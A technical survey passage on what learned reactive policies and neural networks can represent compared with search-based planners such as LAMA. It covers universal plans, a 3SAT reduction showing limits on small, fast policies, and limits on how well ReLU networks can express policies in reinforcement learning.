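# What learned reactive policies can represent compared with domain-independent planners

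## Reactive policies, planners and what it means to represent a policy

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing actions that lead to a goal. A domain-independent planner takes a description of any problem, written in a standard language, and searches through possible sequences of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. A reactive policy is instead a function that takes the current state and the goal and returns the next action without searching. The program using the policy carries out that action, applies the function again to the resulting state, and so on. Most reactive policies under study today are neural networks trained on solved examples or by trial and error.

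A trained network is fast, but it has a fixed number of layers and a fixed way of combining information about objects. This raises the question of which policies such a network can compute at all, however well it is trained. Some answers are theorems, and others come from experiments, where it is easy to mistake a badly trained network for one that could never have computed the right policy. Telling the two cases apart takes some definitions, which are easiest to introduce with a toy problem.

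### A tower of blocks

In Blocksworld, blocks sit on a table or on each other, and a gripper moves them one at a time. Suppose block x is on the table, a is on x, b is on a, and c is on b. Another block, d, stands by itself. The gripper is empty, and the goal is to have nothing on top of x.

STRIPS, the basic formalism of the field, represents a state as the set of atoms that are true in it, and any atom not in the set is false. Here the set is ontable(x), on(a,x), on(b,a), on(c,b), clear(c), ontable(d), clear(d) and handempty. The goal is the single atom clear(x).

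Actions change the set of facts that are true in a state. The action schema unstack(y,z) lifts block y off block z. Its preconditions are on(y,z), clear(y) and handempty; it adds holding(y) and clear(z), and it deletes the three preconditions. Replacing y and z with c and b gives the concrete action unstack(c,b), which applies in this state, but unstack(b,a) does not apply because clear(b) is false. The other three schemas are stack, pickup and putdown.

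The predicates and the schemas make up the *domain*. An *instance* adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Adding forty blocks or changing the goal would make a new instance of the same domain. A plan is a sequence of applicable actions that ends in a state where the goal is true. The shortest plan here has five actions: unstack(c,b), putdown(c), unstack(b,a), putdown(b), unstack(a,x). It doesn't need putdown(a), because x is clear as soon as the gripper lifts a. This setup assumes that the program knows the full state and that each action has one certain outcome.

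### How a planner such as LAMA finds a plan

*The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) describes a system that won the satisficing track of the 2008 International Planning Competition, where any valid plan counts and plans with lower total action cost score higher. Later work on learned policies has often compared against it. LAMA takes as input a domain and an instance in PDDL, the standard planning language. A translation step fills the schemas with the instance's objects and looks for facts that cannot be true together. For example, block c can be on b, on the table or in the gripper, but only one of these at a time, so a single variable for its position can replace several atoms.

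LAMA then searches forward from the initial state. It generates a state's successors, puts them on an "open" list, and next expands the open state with the lowest heuristic value, which is an estimate of the distance to the goal. A "closed" list records the states it has already dealt with, so that it never expands the same one twice.

LAMA derives two heuristics from the action descriptions alone, with no other knowledge about blocks. One is a variant of the heuristic in an older planner, FF, which solves a simplified problem where actions never delete anything. In the tower example, lifting c would then leave handempty true, so the gripper could lift b and a straight afterwards. The simplified problem therefore takes three actions, while the real one takes five. The estimate is too low, but it is quick to compute and falls as the tower comes down.

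The other heuristic counts landmarks, facts that must become true at some point in every plan. Every plan that clears x must make holding(c), clear(b), holding(b), clear(a) and holding(a) true along the way. Deciding whether an arbitrary fact is a landmark is PSPACE-hard, roughly as hard as planning itself, so LAMA uses only the landmarks it can find in advance with little computation. It then gives priority to states with fewer landmarks left to achieve. Together, the two heuristics recover the strategy a person would have suggested for the tower, which is to remove the blocks from the top down.

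Heuristics can also mislead a planner. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes around a warehouse, a box in a corner may be one square from its target but impossible to move. The planner can recover because the alternatives are still on the open list. When the states below the bad one run out or start to look worse, the search takes up one of the alternatives. This backtracking happens in simulation, before the agent acts. LAMA favours the actions that its heuristics recommend. Each time it finds a state with a better value than any before, it takes the next thousand states from those reached by recommended actions. It still keeps the other states, whereas the older FF planner drops them at first and has to start a new search if that fails.

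Because LAMA never discards a state for good, its greedy search is complete. If a plan exists, the search eventually finds one, and if the lists run empty, no plan exists. However, the search may take too long to be useful, since the number of Blocksworld states grows faster than exponentially with the number of blocks and the competition allowed thirty minutes per problem. The guarantee also applies only to the planner's model, so it doesn't hold for a real gripper that sometimes drops things.

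If time remains after it finds a plan, LAMA looks for lower-cost plans by running further searches that also take into account the cost of reaching each state. It restarts each of these searches from the initial state. Richter and Westphal show why this helps with a small grid example in which the first search finds a path of cost 6, continuing that search finds another path of cost 6, and restarting finds one of cost 5. Continuing does worse because the open list is full of states near the end of the first path, while the mistake was made near its start.

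### A policy that clears any block

Planning researchers speak of a *general policy* when a single function is meant to solve every instance of a domain, or of some class of instances within it, whatever the number of objects. There is an immediate snag. Instances share action schemas, but they do not share concrete actions: the right move is unstack(c,b) in one instance and unstack(q,r) in another. Bonet and Geffner (2018), in *Features, Projections, and Representation Change for Generalized Planning*, get round this by describing states through features that make sense in every instance. For the class of problems with goal clear(x) and an initially empty gripper, two features are enough. H is true when the gripper holds a block, and n is the number of blocks above x. The policy has two rules:

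- {not H, n > 0} → {H, n decreases}
- {H} → {not H}

If the gripper is empty and there are blocks above x, the policy allows any action that picks up one of them. If the gripper holds a block, the policy allows any action that releases it without changing n, the number of blocks above x. If a rule's right-hand side omits a feature, that feature must keep its value, so the held block c may go on the table or on top of d, but not back on the tower.

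Neither rule mentions a particular block or the number of blocks, so one proof can show that the policy is correct for all towers. *General Policies, Subgoal Structure, and Planning Width* (Bonet and Geffner, 2023) shows that a policy solves a class of instances exactly when it is closed (in every non-goal state it can reach, it allows some action) and acyclic (it never returns to an earlier state). This policy is closed because a held block can always go on the table, and if the gripper is empty and x is not clear, the gripper can pick up the top block of the tower. It is acyclic because each pick-up lowers n, and each put-down leaves n unchanged and turns H off, so the pair (n, H) decreases lexicographically at every step.

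Programs can find such policies too. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) report a policy that their system learned for this same class, and prove that it always works. It uses a third feature, whether x is clear, because the encoding does not count a block in the gripper as clear, so n = 0 does not guarantee the goal if the gripper is holding x. The two-rule policy never picks up x, so this case does not arise in instances that start with an empty gripper.

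A value function V, which estimates the number of steps left from each state, can also represent a policy. The *greedy policy* for V moves to the successor state with the lowest value. For clearing x, *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) gives the function V = 2n + H, where n is the number of blocks above x and H is 1 if the gripper is holding a block and 0 otherwise. Each block above x takes one action to lift and one to put down. With three blocks above x and an empty gripper, V = 2·3 + 0 = 6.

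| State | n | H | 2n + H | Actions still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| after unstack(c,b) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| after putdown(c) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| after unstack(b,a) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| after putdown(b) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| after unstack(a,x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns differ by one because the short formula also counts putting down the final block, which the goal does not require. Ståhlberg and colleagues give an exact formula later in the same paper, with 2k − 1 steps for k blocks above x and one more if the gripper is full, which gives the correct 5. The difference does not affect the choice of action, because the short formula is one step too high in every state where something still sits on x, and the ranking of successors stays the same. The initial state has two legal moves. Lifting c leads to a state with value 5 and picking up d leads to one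 with value 7, so the greedy policy lifts c.

Strictly speaking, a greedy policy uses one step of lookahead. It needs a model of the actions to generate the successor states, and it must evaluate V once for each of them. It does not look further ahead or backtrack.

### What each side has to work with

A planner has a correct model of the actions and time to search for a plan, and it solves each new instance from scratch. A reactive policy learns from training data beforehand. At run time, it must choose each move after one pass through the network, or one pass per successor state.

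A learned reactive policy usually depends on search done earlier, to produce its training data. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained on up to 40,000 states per domain, each labelled with its true distance to the goal, which they computed with A*, an ordinary optimal search algorithm. They then trained each network for up to twelve hours on GPUs. That is far too much computation for a single problem, but it may be well justified for a hundred thousand problems from the same domain, provided that the policy carries over to instances larger than those in the training set. For the clear(x) task, for example, the training instances had 2 to 9 blocks and the test instances had 12 to 17.

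### Where learned general policies came from

The idea of learning one policy for a whole domain is older than deep learning. Khardon (1997), in *Learning Action Strategies for Planning Domains*, presented L2Act, a program that learns an ordered list of logical rules from a domain description and solved problems. In each state, the policy takes the action given by the first rule whose condition some objects satisfy. The lists solved roughly 80 percent of problems with 8 blocks, the training size, and 60 percent of problems with 20. Martín and Geffner (2004), in *Learning Generalized Policies from Planning Examples Using Concept Languages*, replaced the rules with a notation for classes of objects (such as "the blocks above x") and got a better Blocksworld policy from fewer examples. Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, needed no solved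 examples. Their system simulates its current policy, learns an improved one from the simulations, and repeats. It took second place out of three in one track of a 2004 competition. They learned policies directly because no earlier attempt they knew of to learn value functions in these domains had generalized well across different numbers of objects.

Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, introduced deep networks and the phrase "generalized reactive policy" to this area. They ran the FF planner on Sokoban puzzles and trained a network to imitate its plans from images of the board. The network solved 97 percent of puzzles with one box and 87 percent with two. For users who need a guarantee, they suggested using the network's estimate of plan length as a heuristic in a conventional search. Much of the work since then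 uses graph neural networks, which keep a vector for each object and update it with messages from related objects. Work on symbolic policies, which people can read and prove correct, has also continued. But as Bonet and Geffner (2025) acknowledge in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, earlier methods for learning such policies could handle only a few hundred states and features. Their newer method learns from sampled plans to overcome this limit.

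### Four questions that people run together

If a learned policy works on towers of nine blocks but fails on towers of twenty, the question of what went wrong can mean at least four different things.

In the weakest sense, a correct policy exists whenever the instances are solvable, because a table could list a good action for every state (a "universal plan"), though this puts no limit on the table's size. Whether a fast policy exists depends partly on what counts as correct. In Blocksworld, a simple policy that puts every block on the table and then builds the target towers from the bottom up always reaches the goal, but often uses more moves than necessary. Finding shortest plans is NP-hard, as Bonet and Geffner (2023) note, so we shouldn't expect a fast policy that produces them.

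A network can express a policy if some setting of its weights computes the policy exactly. Whether it can do so can depend on details that look cosmetic, such as how the state is described. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) considers an agent that has to reach a cell in a grid with obstacles. Standard graph networks can learn this task when each cell is an object and atoms state which cells are adjacent, but they cannot express a solution when the atoms describe positions by separate row and column coordinates. The grid and the correct moves are the same in both cases, but the coordinate description requires the network to relate more objects at once.

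Even if some setting of a network's weights gives a good policy, the training data may not single it out. A network trained only on towers of up to nine blocks can fit the data perfectly with a counter that stops at nine. In *Learning to take actions*, Khardon (1999) proved that one class of rule-based strategies can be learned in polynomial time, in the probabilistic sense usual in learning theory. Such guarantees cover new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems, but not larger ones. Geffner and Bonet (2026) acknowledge in their conference tutorial, *Learning General Representations to Act and Plan*, that one finds a policy that solves a small finite set of instances and *expects* it to solve the whole class.

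A network that can represent a good policy may still not learn it in a particular training run. The abstract of a CiTIUS lecture, *Generalized Planning With Graph Neural Networks*, sets the standard that a policy must either generalize almost perfectly to larger instances or have a logical explanation for its failure. Experimental results do not always meet this standard. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained two versions of their network on the same data, one that added incoming messages together and one that took their approximate maximum. Of 306 test problems, the maximum version solved 300 with shortest plans and the adding version solved 242. In Gripper, a domain where a robot carries balls between rooms, the maximum version solved 39 out of 39 and the adding version 31. Yet they had written out an optimal value function for Gripper by hand, using only features that, according to the theory,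 such networks can compute. They say that the theory does not explain the difference. The two versions also used different regularization, so the way of combining messages may not fully account for the gap. Each score comes from the best of five training runs, chosen by error on validation problems, so an average run may well have done worse.

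## Why a small, fast policy cannot solve every solvable problem

A table that lists a good action for every state would be a perfect reactive policy if it could be stored. Planning researchers began to argue about the size of such tables after Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that robots should act from something close to one. His planner received a goal but no initial state, so it could not commit to a single course of events. It used the action schemas to work out a suitable reaction to each anticipated situation, and Schoppers called the result a *universal plan*. In one of his examples, a baby occasionally knocks over the blocks in a blocks world. A robot with a universal plan chooses its action from the blocks' current positions, regardless of how they got there.

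Later papers define a universal plan as a function from the set of possible situations to the set of primitive actions. A primitive action is one the agent can carry out immediately, so "stop and think" does not count. For a fixed goal, a universal plan is therefore the same thing as a reactive policy, which is the newer term.

### Ginsberg's counting argument

In 1989 Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, argued that universal plans are too big to store, even if the work of computing them costs nothing. His argument has four premises:

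1. The agent has n on/off sensors. They are independent, so each of the 2^n combinations of readings is a situation that can occur.
2. The readings are enough to determine the right action, so the plan has to give an action for each of the 2^n situations.
3. The agent stores the plan as a circuit of logic gates, each with two inputs and one output.
4. The plan that the agent needs is a typical function, no simpler than one picked at random.

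He is less open about the fourth premise than about the others, but the argument needs it.

With ten on/off sensors and one on/off actuator, there are 1,024 possible situations. A plan chooses on or off in each, so there are 2^1024 plans. A circuit of g two-input gates is determined by the type of each gate (one of 16) and the source of each wire. With n sensors and a actuators, there are therefore at most 16^g · (g + n)^(2g + a) such circuits. For 50 gates, this is less than 2^797, so circuits of this size can express fewer than one in 2^227 of the plans.

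Ginsberg concluded that the number of gates must in general grow on the order of 2^n. The exact figure is slightly lower. According to Beame and Sabharwal's lecture notes *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (2004), Shannon proved in 1949 that nearly all functions of n bits need about 2^n/n gates, and Lupanov proved in 1965 that this many are always enough. For an agent with 100 sensors, that is still more than 10^28 gates. Accepting roughly the right action doesn't help much, because the count stays exponential even if the circuit only has to decide whether to act.

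Ginsberg's example was a set of nine lettered blocks that the agent must stack to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson had already built a universal plan for this goal, but it relied on special sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first to clear a given block. Ginsberg reasonably found it unsurprising that a plan was easy to write with those sensors. The two-rule policy for clear(x) is similarly small partly because it receives the number of blocks above x as an input instead of computing it.

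He also noticed that his argument seemed to show that planning is impossible, since a computer that runs a planner is a collection of gates too. He answered that people evidently solve planning problems by figuring out what to do, so programs might do the same, but he admitted that this was delicate.

The difficulty is worse than he suggested. There are only 2^s programs of s bits, so most functions of n bits have no program much shorter than 2^n bits, even with no limit on running time. A planner can be a short program because the action schemas and the goal determine the right actions, so those actions are not arbitrary. But this explanation requires rejecting the fourth premise, and if we reject it for planners, we must also reject it for policies. The counting argument then gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

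### Structure, memory and variables

Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989) attacked the same premise. Chapman pointed out that the counting argument would also imply that vision needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels, and that business data processing is infeasible. Both tasks are feasible because they have structure that a program can exploit.

Blockhead, a program written in a day to address the fruitcake problem, copies any stack of lettered blocks it sees. It worked in a demonstration with 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in all of them. It makes decisions with a circuit of 152 gates, which controls a simple visual system with a handful of markers, or pointers to places in the image. Blockhead puts one marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy and finds another block with the same letter. If anything is on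 top of that block, it moves a marker up to the top of the pile and moves the blocks to the table one at a time. Then it puts the matching block in place, moves the first marker up by one block and repeats the routine. It never records where the other blocks are, because their positions don't affect the next move.

Blockhead solves the fruitcake example, but it does not quite meet the definition. The 152 gates do not include the visual system, which searches for letters and, in Chapman's implementation, reads the blocks' positions directly from the simulator. The markers are also a form of memory, so Blockhead can act differently on two occasions when its sensors give the same readings, which a universal plan cannot do. Chapman acknowledged this, and gave memory as his other reason why the counting argument did not apply to his programs.

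*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans on the grounds that they store reactions for whole classes of situations, and so use extra memory to respond faster. Schoppers thought that Ginsberg had argued for using only time, and that a sensible design would use some time and some memory. The disagreement was narrower than the titles suggest, since Ginsberg had said that he would not object to planning in advance for all the reasonably likely contingencies. In a rejoinder, *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) distinguished plans that specify an action in every situation from caches that cover only some situations and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He had also accepted Nilsson's suggestion that one entry in the table could be "call the planner", though he thought that this reduced the universal plan to a way of storing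 plans.

Five years later, Schoppers (1994) quantified the role of structure in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*. He dropped the assumption that sensors are independent and counted only the w states that can occur. An average plan without variables then has a size of about w/log w, which is still very large because N blocks have roughly N^N states. But the universal plans for Blocksworld grew only as N^3. For 20 blocks, ignoring constant factors, the average plan has a size of about 10^24, compared with 8,000 for the Blocksworld plan.

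Schoppers traced the saving to variables that the program binds while it runs. A rule can refer to "the block on top of y" and find out which block that is when the time comes, so one rule does the work of many table entries. He also gave a general estimate for plans with variables:

(w / log w)^(1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v))

Here p is the number of preconditions per action, v is the number of those that introduce a new variable, and b is the number of objects each variable could stand for. If v = 0, the exponent is 1 and there is no saving. With three preconditions, one new variable and ten candidate objects, the exponent is about 0.44, so the plan grows a little more slowly than the square root of w/log w. This formula only estimates expected size, so it cannot show that any particular domain has a small plan.

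### Policies that must take the shortest route

Neither side had proved anything about a specific planning problem. The counting argument shows that most functions are complicated, but the functions needed to solve planning problems might all be among the simple ones. Ruling that out requires a family of planning problems for which the existence of a small policy would imply something widely believed to be false.

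Selman (1994), in *Near-Optimal Plans, Tractability, and Reactivity*, found one in Blocksworld. Selman started from a result by Gupta and Nau (1991), in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning*, that finding shortest plans is NP-hard even if the goal gives the position of every block. NP is the class of yes/no problems where a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, though it may be hard to find. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

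NP-hardness alone does not rule out a small, fast policy. It concerns a single program that has to solve each instance from scratch, while the designer of a policy can spend years on one goal in advance and build the results into the policy. The complexity class P/poly allows for such preparation. A problem is in P/poly if a program can solve it in polynomial time given a hint, called advice, that has polynomial length and is the same for all inputs of a given length. The advice need not be computable. P/poly even contains undecidable problems, as Beame and Sabharwal note, because one bit of advice for each length n can encode whether the n-th computer program ever halts.

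Selman proved that, unless NP is contained in P/poly, there is a Blocksworld goal for which no universal plan of polynomial size and running time always produces a shortest plan. No matter how it is trained, a network of reasonable size may therefore be unable to imitate shortest plans in every state.

Blocksworld is easy if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest, because a policy can put every block on the table first. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Backstrom, 1996) proves that allowing longer plans does not make planning easy in general.

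### Writing a logic puzzle as a planning problem

Two properties make the definition of a universal plan stricter. A plan is *sound* if it only chooses actions that apply in the current state and signals success exactly when the goal is true. It may also signal that it gives up. A plan is *acceptance-complete* if following it from any state where the goal is reachable leads to the goal after finitely many steps. This is a weak requirement, because the route can be any finite length.

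The theorem uses 3SAT, a standard hard problem in NP. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses with three literals each, where a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause such as (u1 or not-u2 or u3) is true if at least one of its literals is true. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. A polynomial-time method for 3SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

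With n variables there are 2n literals and so (2n)^3 = 8n^3 possible clauses, if one counts different orders and repeated literals separately. The planning problem has three kinds of atoms. T(i) means that variable i has the value true, F(i) means that it has the value false, and C(j) means that clause j needs no further attention. The actions are:

- Set variable i to true. This requires that neither T(i) nor F(i) holds, and adds T(i).
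- Set variable i to false. This has the same preconditions, and adds F(i).
- Tick off clause j, if it contains variable i without negation. This requires T(i) and not C(j), and adds C(j).
- Tick off clause j, if it contains the negation of variable i. This requires F(i) and not C(j), and adds C(j).

The goal is to have C(j) for every possible clause j. To encode a particular formula, the initial state consists of C(j) for every clause j *not* in the formula. A plan then only has to achieve C(j) for the formula's own clauses, which is possible exactly when some assignment makes them all true.

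For n = 3 there are 6^3 = 216 clause atoms. The three T atoms and three F atoms bring the total to 222. No action deletes anything, and each one adds an atom that was false before, so no plan can have more than 222 steps. (The true maximum is at most 219, because T(i) and F(i) never hold together.)

Take the formula with these four clauses:

- not-u1 or u2 or u3
- not-u1 or u2 or not-u3
- not-u1 or not-u2 or u3
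- not-u1 or not-u2 or not-u3

In the initial state, 212 clause atoms are true and four are missing. If the policy sets u1 to false, it can immediately mark all four clauses as satisfied and finish in five actions. If it sets u1 to true, every combination of values for u2 and u3 leaves one of the clauses false. No action removes T(1), so this one legal move makes the problem unsolvable. A planner that tries the move in simulation can backtrack and try the other value, but a policy that has already acted cannot.

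A problem without deletions can still be hard when some preconditions require an atom to be *false*. Here, adding T(1) permanently blocks F(1). The FF heuristic also uses problems without deletions, as a quick approximation, but in those an extra fact never blocks an action.

### From a small policy to a collapse

All formulas with n variables give planning problems with the same atoms, actions and goal. These problems differ only in the initial state, so a single universal plan for this goal has to handle every formula of that size.

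Suppose that for every n there is a sound and acceptance-complete universal plan U_n for this goal, and that one fixed polynomial in n bounds both its size and its running time. We can then decide whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable by starting from its initial state and repeatedly running U_n and applying the action it returns, until it signals success or failure. Soundness guarantees that every action is legal, and each legal action adds a new atom, so this loop ends after at most 8n^3 + 2n actions. Each round takes polynomial time, so the whole procedure does too.

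The answer is also correct. If the formula is satisfiable, the goal is reachable, and by acceptance-completeness U_n reaches it and signals success. If the formula is not satisfiable, no sequence of legal actions reaches the goal, and a sound plan can signal success only at the goal. So the procedure solves 3SAT in polynomial time, with U_n as its advice. Since 3SAT is NP-complete, all of NP would be in P/poly.

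Few complexity theorists believe this, because of a theorem that Karp and Lipton published in 1982. The theorem concerns the *polynomial hierarchy*, a sequence of problem classes that begins with P and NP. In an NP problem, we must decide whether some y passes an easy test. The next level includes questions such as "is there an x such that every y passes the test?" and "does every x have some y that passes the test?". Each further alternation of "some" and "every" adds another level. The standard conjecture is that the levels are all different, though nobody has proved it.

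The policy U_n would make this ladder collapse. Take a claim of the form "every x has some y that passes the test". For any particular x, whether such a y exists is an NP question, so it can be turned into a 3SAT formula and then a planning instance. With small, fast policies available, the claim is equivalent to "some small policy reaches the goal for every x", which puts "some" before "every". It is easy to check the policy on any x by running it and confirming that its actions are legal and that the goal is true at the end. The two kinds of question on the second level would then be equally hard, and all the higher levels would collapse to the second.

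Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström improved the work in a later version, *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* (2000). They used a newer result to show that the hierarchy would collapse even further, to a class that probably lies strictly inside the second level. They also restated the definitions for whole classes of problems, because a single universal plan has inputs of one fixed size and asking whether its running time is polynomial makes no sense.

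This limit does not depend on the plans being long. Every solvable formula with three variables has a plan of at most 222 steps. *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* (Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson, 2012) describes a reactive plan as a compact representation of a large set of plans, one for each state from which the goal is reachable. For the 3SAT family, each plan is short, but there is probably no small representation of all of them.

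### Why the way a network was trained makes no difference

The proof does not depend on how U_n was produced. Advice can be any string of polynomial length, including one that no computer could find. A neural network with a million 16-bit weights is a string of 16 million bits, and one pass through it is a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and simple functions, which a circuit of comparable size can carry out. If the number of weights, their precision and the number of operations per pass all grow polynomially with the size of the problem, the network is a candidate for U_n and the theorem applies to it. This is true whether the weights come from reinforcement learning, from training on perfect plans computed by a supercomputer, or from an oracle that supplies the best possible weights.

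The condition on precision is necessary because a weight with unlimited digits, which no real network has, could store the whole exponentially large table in its decimal expansion.

The theorem also applies to some variations on the basic design. A greedy policy evaluates one successor state for each applicable action, and there are only polynomially many. A graph neural network has the same weights for every n, but its computation for a given n still fits in a polynomial-size circuit. If a policy that chose its actions at random reached the goal from every solvable initial state with probability at least two-thirds, repeated runs would make the error arbitrarily small. Beame and Sabharwal note that P/poly contains every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve in this sense, and the same argument works with advice, so NP would again lie inside P/poly. For the 3SAT family, the result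 also holds for policies with a polynomial-size memory, because the loop in the proof can carry the memory from one action to the next.

### What extra space or extra time buys

The theorem rules out only policies that are both small and fast. Jonsson and Backstrom show that if either condition is dropped, every problem in their formalism has a universal plan that also recognizes unsolvable states immediately.

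If size doesn't matter, the designer can store an optimal action for every state in a balanced decision tree. The agent finds the action for its current state by checking whether each atom is true. With 222 atoms, this takes only 222 checks, but the tree has 2^222 leaves, or about 10^67.

If time doesn't matter, the agent can use a planner as its policy. In every state, the planner computes a shortest plan to the goal and outputs the first action. The domain and the goal are inputs, so the program is the same size for every problem. A shortest plan can be exponentially long, but the program never has to store all of it. It can guess the plan one action at a time and store only the current state. Savitch's theorem turns this guessing into a deterministic search that still uses polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

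This replanner is also a universal plan, since it maps each state to an action, and it could choose the same action as the decision tree in every state. Whether a policy is reactive, in the sense used here, depends on how much it computes before each action.

The replanner must find shortest plans, or it may never reach the goal. Jonsson and Backstrom give a small example with two atoms, p and q, and the goal p. The action p+ adds p if it is false. The action q+ adds q if it is false, and q− deletes q if it is true. From any state where p is false, p+ reaches the goal in one step. Suppose the planner's plans are valid but not always shortest. In the state where only q is true, it returns the plan q−, p+. The agent carries out q− and plans again. Neither atom is now true, and the planner returns q+, p+. The agent carries out q+ and is back where it started. It toggles q forever, even though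 every plan is valid.

A shortest-plan replanner avoids the loop because each action brings it one step closer to the goal. An agent that followed either wasteful plan to the end would also reach the goal. The loop occurs because the agent discards each wasteful plan after one action, as any memoryless policy does. In Bonet and Geffner's terms for general policies, the toggling policy is closed but not acyclic.

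If shortest plans for a class of problems can be computed in polynomial time, the replanner is a small, fast policy that always succeeds. For classes where only longer plans are easy to find, Jonsson and Backstrom left open whether such a policy always exists. Blocksworld is one of these classes, and it has such a policy.

Jonsson and colleagues also considered a third measure, the number of actions, in domains where every action can be undone. There, a policy that picks among the available moves at random makes each choice quickly and will eventually reach any reachable goal. The expected number of steps is at most the number of states times the number of connections between them. With only ten atoms, this bound can exceed 500 million. Planning in such domains is no easier in the worst case than planning in general, and in some instances even the shortest plan is exponentially long. In the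 3SAT family, where a wrong move is permanent, the random policy is not guaranteed to reach the goal.

| Policy | Size | Computation per action | Actions before reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree over all states | exponential | polynomial | as few as possible |
| Replanner with shortest plans | constant | exponential in the worst case | as few as possible |
| Random moves, if every action can be undone | polynomial | polynomial | exponential in the worst case |

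In tests against Graphplan, a deterministic planner of the time, neither the randomized planner nor Graphplan was consistently faster.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem depends on the conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. If it does collapse, small, fast policies might exist after all, though a collapse would also have consequences far beyond planning.

The theorem is also an asymptotic, worst-case result. With three variables, a policy could easily try all eight assignments before its first move. The theorem does not establish the value of n at which a network of a given size must start to fail, or how many formulas such a network would get wrong. A policy might solve nearly every problem that comes up in practice and still not be acceptance-complete. Since the proof concerns one artificial family of problems, it implies nothing about Gripper or any other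 domain with a simple general policy, so a trained network's failure in such a domain must have another explanation.

The 3SAT family is fairly ordinary, though. Its actions have at most two preconditions and delete nothing, and its plans are short. Jonsson and Backstrom point out that such problems belong to NP, while planning in general is PSPACE-complete and so presumably harder. They also warn against reading their result too negatively. They think it highly probable that universal plans would have great advantages in rapidly changing domains, and they see the main task as finding out which problems have efficient universal plans.

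A planner that must answer in polynomial time cannot solve all of these problems either, unless P = NP. The theorem about policies needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because a policy can benefit from unlimited preparation for its one goal, while a planner starts with none. The theorem adds that even unlimited preparation is probably not enough.

The planner's only advantage over a network is that it can keep searching. With 30 binary variables, it can try all of the roughly one billion assignments if necessary, while a network with a fixed number of layers must output an action after the same amount of computation whether the state is easy or hard.

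## Environments whose rules are simple but whose best actions are not

The 3SAT domain probably has no small, fast policy, even though it has only four kinds of actions. A planner needs only the domain's rules. If environments often have rules that are much simpler than their best actions, an agent may do better to store the rules and work out its actions as it goes. Several papers on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have tried to make this comparison precise.

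A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an environment by its states, its actions, a transition function that gives the next state, and a reward function that gives a number for each action in each state. The transition and reward functions together are the *model*. The optimal policy earns the most total reward. The optimal value function gives the total that this policy would earn from each state, and the optimal Q-function gives the total for taking a particular action first and acting optimally afterwards.

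### Doubling a number

Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment whose state is a single number s between 0 and 1. It has two actions:

- Action 0 moves to 2s, minus 1 if the result is 1 or more.
- Action 1 moves to 2s + 2^(−H), again keeping only the part after the decimal point.

The agent receives a reward of 1 in any state where s is at least 1/2, and a small penalty whenever it takes action 1. The horizon H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. Each step multiplies the weight of future rewards by 1 − 1/H, so rewards much more than H steps away count for little.

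The rules are easier to follow in binary. Doubling s shifts its digits one place to the left, and the first digit drops off. The agent earns 1 whenever the first digit is 1. Action 1 also adds 1 to the digit that has just arrived in position H, which will reach the front H − 1 steps later. The best policy is therefore to take action 1 when digit H + 1 of the current state is 0, which turns it into a 1, and to take action 0 when that digit is already 1.

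With H = 4, for example, the state 0.375 is 0.01100 in binary. Its fifth digit is 0, so the agent should take action 1, which leads to 0.8125. The nearby state 0.40625 is 0.01101, so the agent should take action 0, which also leads to 0.8125. Taking action 1 at 0.375 incurs a penalty of about 0.21 in exchange for a later reward with a discounted value of about 0.32.

So the best action changes every 1/32 of the way along the line. In general, the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces, which is 32 for H = 4, 2,048 for H = 10 and over two million for H = 20. The transition function for each action has at most three straight pieces, whatever the value of H. The optimal value function is a fractal with no smooth stretch.

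A network with ReLU units, the most common kind, computes a function made of straight pieces. If the network takes one number as input and has a single hidden layer of d units, the function has at most d + 1 pieces, so the network would need about two million units for H = 20. A few more layers help, but with any fixed number of layers the width must still grow exponentially with H.

Dong and colleagues prove that any policy earning at least 92 percent of the optimal reward needs exponentially many pieces. A policy that takes the same action throughout an interval of width 2^(−H) is wrong in half of that interval. The agent cannot avoid the states where it is wrong, because repeated doubling spreads it almost evenly over the line. Still, by their formula for the optimal value, always taking action 0 earns about 73 percent of the optimum when H is large.

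The result depends heavily on how the network receives the state. If each binary digit of s were a separate input, the optimal policy would be a NOT gate on digit H + 1. Extra layers would also help, since each can carry out one doubling. Dong and colleagues note that a model with H layers can represent the Q-function, but they found such a model hard to train even on a toy problem. The example therefore shows a limit on shallow networks that read s as one number. This is much weaker than the 3SAT theorem, which covers polynomial-size networks of any depth.

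### How often this happens by chance

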